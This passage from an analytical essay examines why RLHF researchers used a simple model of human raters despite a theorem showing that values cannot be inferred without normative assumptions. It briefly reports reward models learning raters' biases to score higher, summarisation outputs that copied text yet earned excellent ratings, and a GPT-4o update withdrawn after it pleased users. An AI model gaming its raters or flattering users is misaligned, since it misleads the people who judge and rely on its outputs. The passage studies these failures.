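The best-documented reason is that the simple human model worked for the tasks of the time. With 5,000 human judgements, Ziegler's team trained a model to write descriptive story continuations, which people preferred to the original model's 86 per cent of the time. Leike told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that reward modeling had been able to tackle every problem his team had tried, including following spoken-style instructions in three-dimensional worlds. He was surprised at how far it had scaled. A more accurate model of human error would therefore have added work without an obvious gain. Leike and colleagues had also made low cost a requirement, arguing that developers would otherwise have a reason to build unaligned systems.

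Some builders also had good reason to distrust negative theorems. Leike's doctoral thesis showed that AIXI, an idealised mathematical model of a general AI, is not optimal in any objective sense, because its optimality depends on the universal Turing machine used to define it. Armstrong and Mindermann met the same dependence when they had to exclude strange programming languages. Leike then turned to experiments because reinforcement learning with neural networks was succeeding even though the available theory implied that it shouldn't. Theorists could construct a problem with only two states in which a much simpler method broke down. Someone with this experience might naturally expect a worst-case result about inferring values to matter little in practice too, but that is conjecture, since Leike's remarks were about the theory of learning algorithms. The analogy also has a weakness, because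 engineers can tell that a learning algorithm has broken down from its falling score, but a reward model that learns its raters' biases scores higher.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner needs normative assumptions but gave no procedure for finding them, and this probably mattered, since the comparison formula fits on one line and can be used to train a network. In the same interview, Leike complained that parts of the safety community spent too long looking for the best approach before trying anything, and said he preferred to think for a while, build something and think again. He did not name the theorem. The lack of a method does not explain everything, because developers did add normative assumptions when they instructed raters and wrote principles, and they arrived at those assumptions by looking at bad outputs.

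It is also documented that researchers used the same kind of judgement for training and testing. In 2017 Christiano's team proposed that, when a task had no score, the agent should be evaluated by how well it satisfied the person's preferences. This may have hidden the need for a better model of the human, but that is conjecture, and the copying episode is evidence against the strong version of it. Ziegler's team noticed the mismatch despite excellent ratings, because its members read the outputs and knew what a summary should look like. The explanation is more plausible for later products, whose answers cover subjects that no research team can check by reading.

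The separation between institutions explains less than it seems to. Leike said the machine-learning and long-term safety communities had been "somewhat disjoined" and urged safety researchers to write papers for conferences such as NeurIPS instead of vague blog posts. But Armstrong and Mindermann's paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2018, and the two communities had shared authors and readers since the first RLHF paper. According to Dragan, Rohin Shah, who put together the *Value Learning* essays, was running the AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind by 2024.

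Shah's own views suggest another explanation, that some of the people who knew the theory best didn't think it predicted disaster. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, he doubted that an AI is best pictured as an objective plus an intelligence that will pursue any objective it is given. He thought that training on a reward gives a system many habits that tend to earn reward, and that this weakens arguments in which one wrong objective leads to catastrophe. He also expected AI to improve gradually, so that researchers would see failures early and fix them. His example was unfair AI systems, which prompted a lot of research while companies kept using them, as he thought they should. He knew that others expected developers to patch the visible symptom and release the system again.

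The work on summaries supports Shah, because one team reported a failure in 2019 and an overlapping team had largely fixed its cause a year later. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update supports both sides. The company corrected the model within days, but it had released the update partly because users liked it. Six years earlier, its own researchers had warned against relying on the same people's judgements to train a model and to evaluate it.
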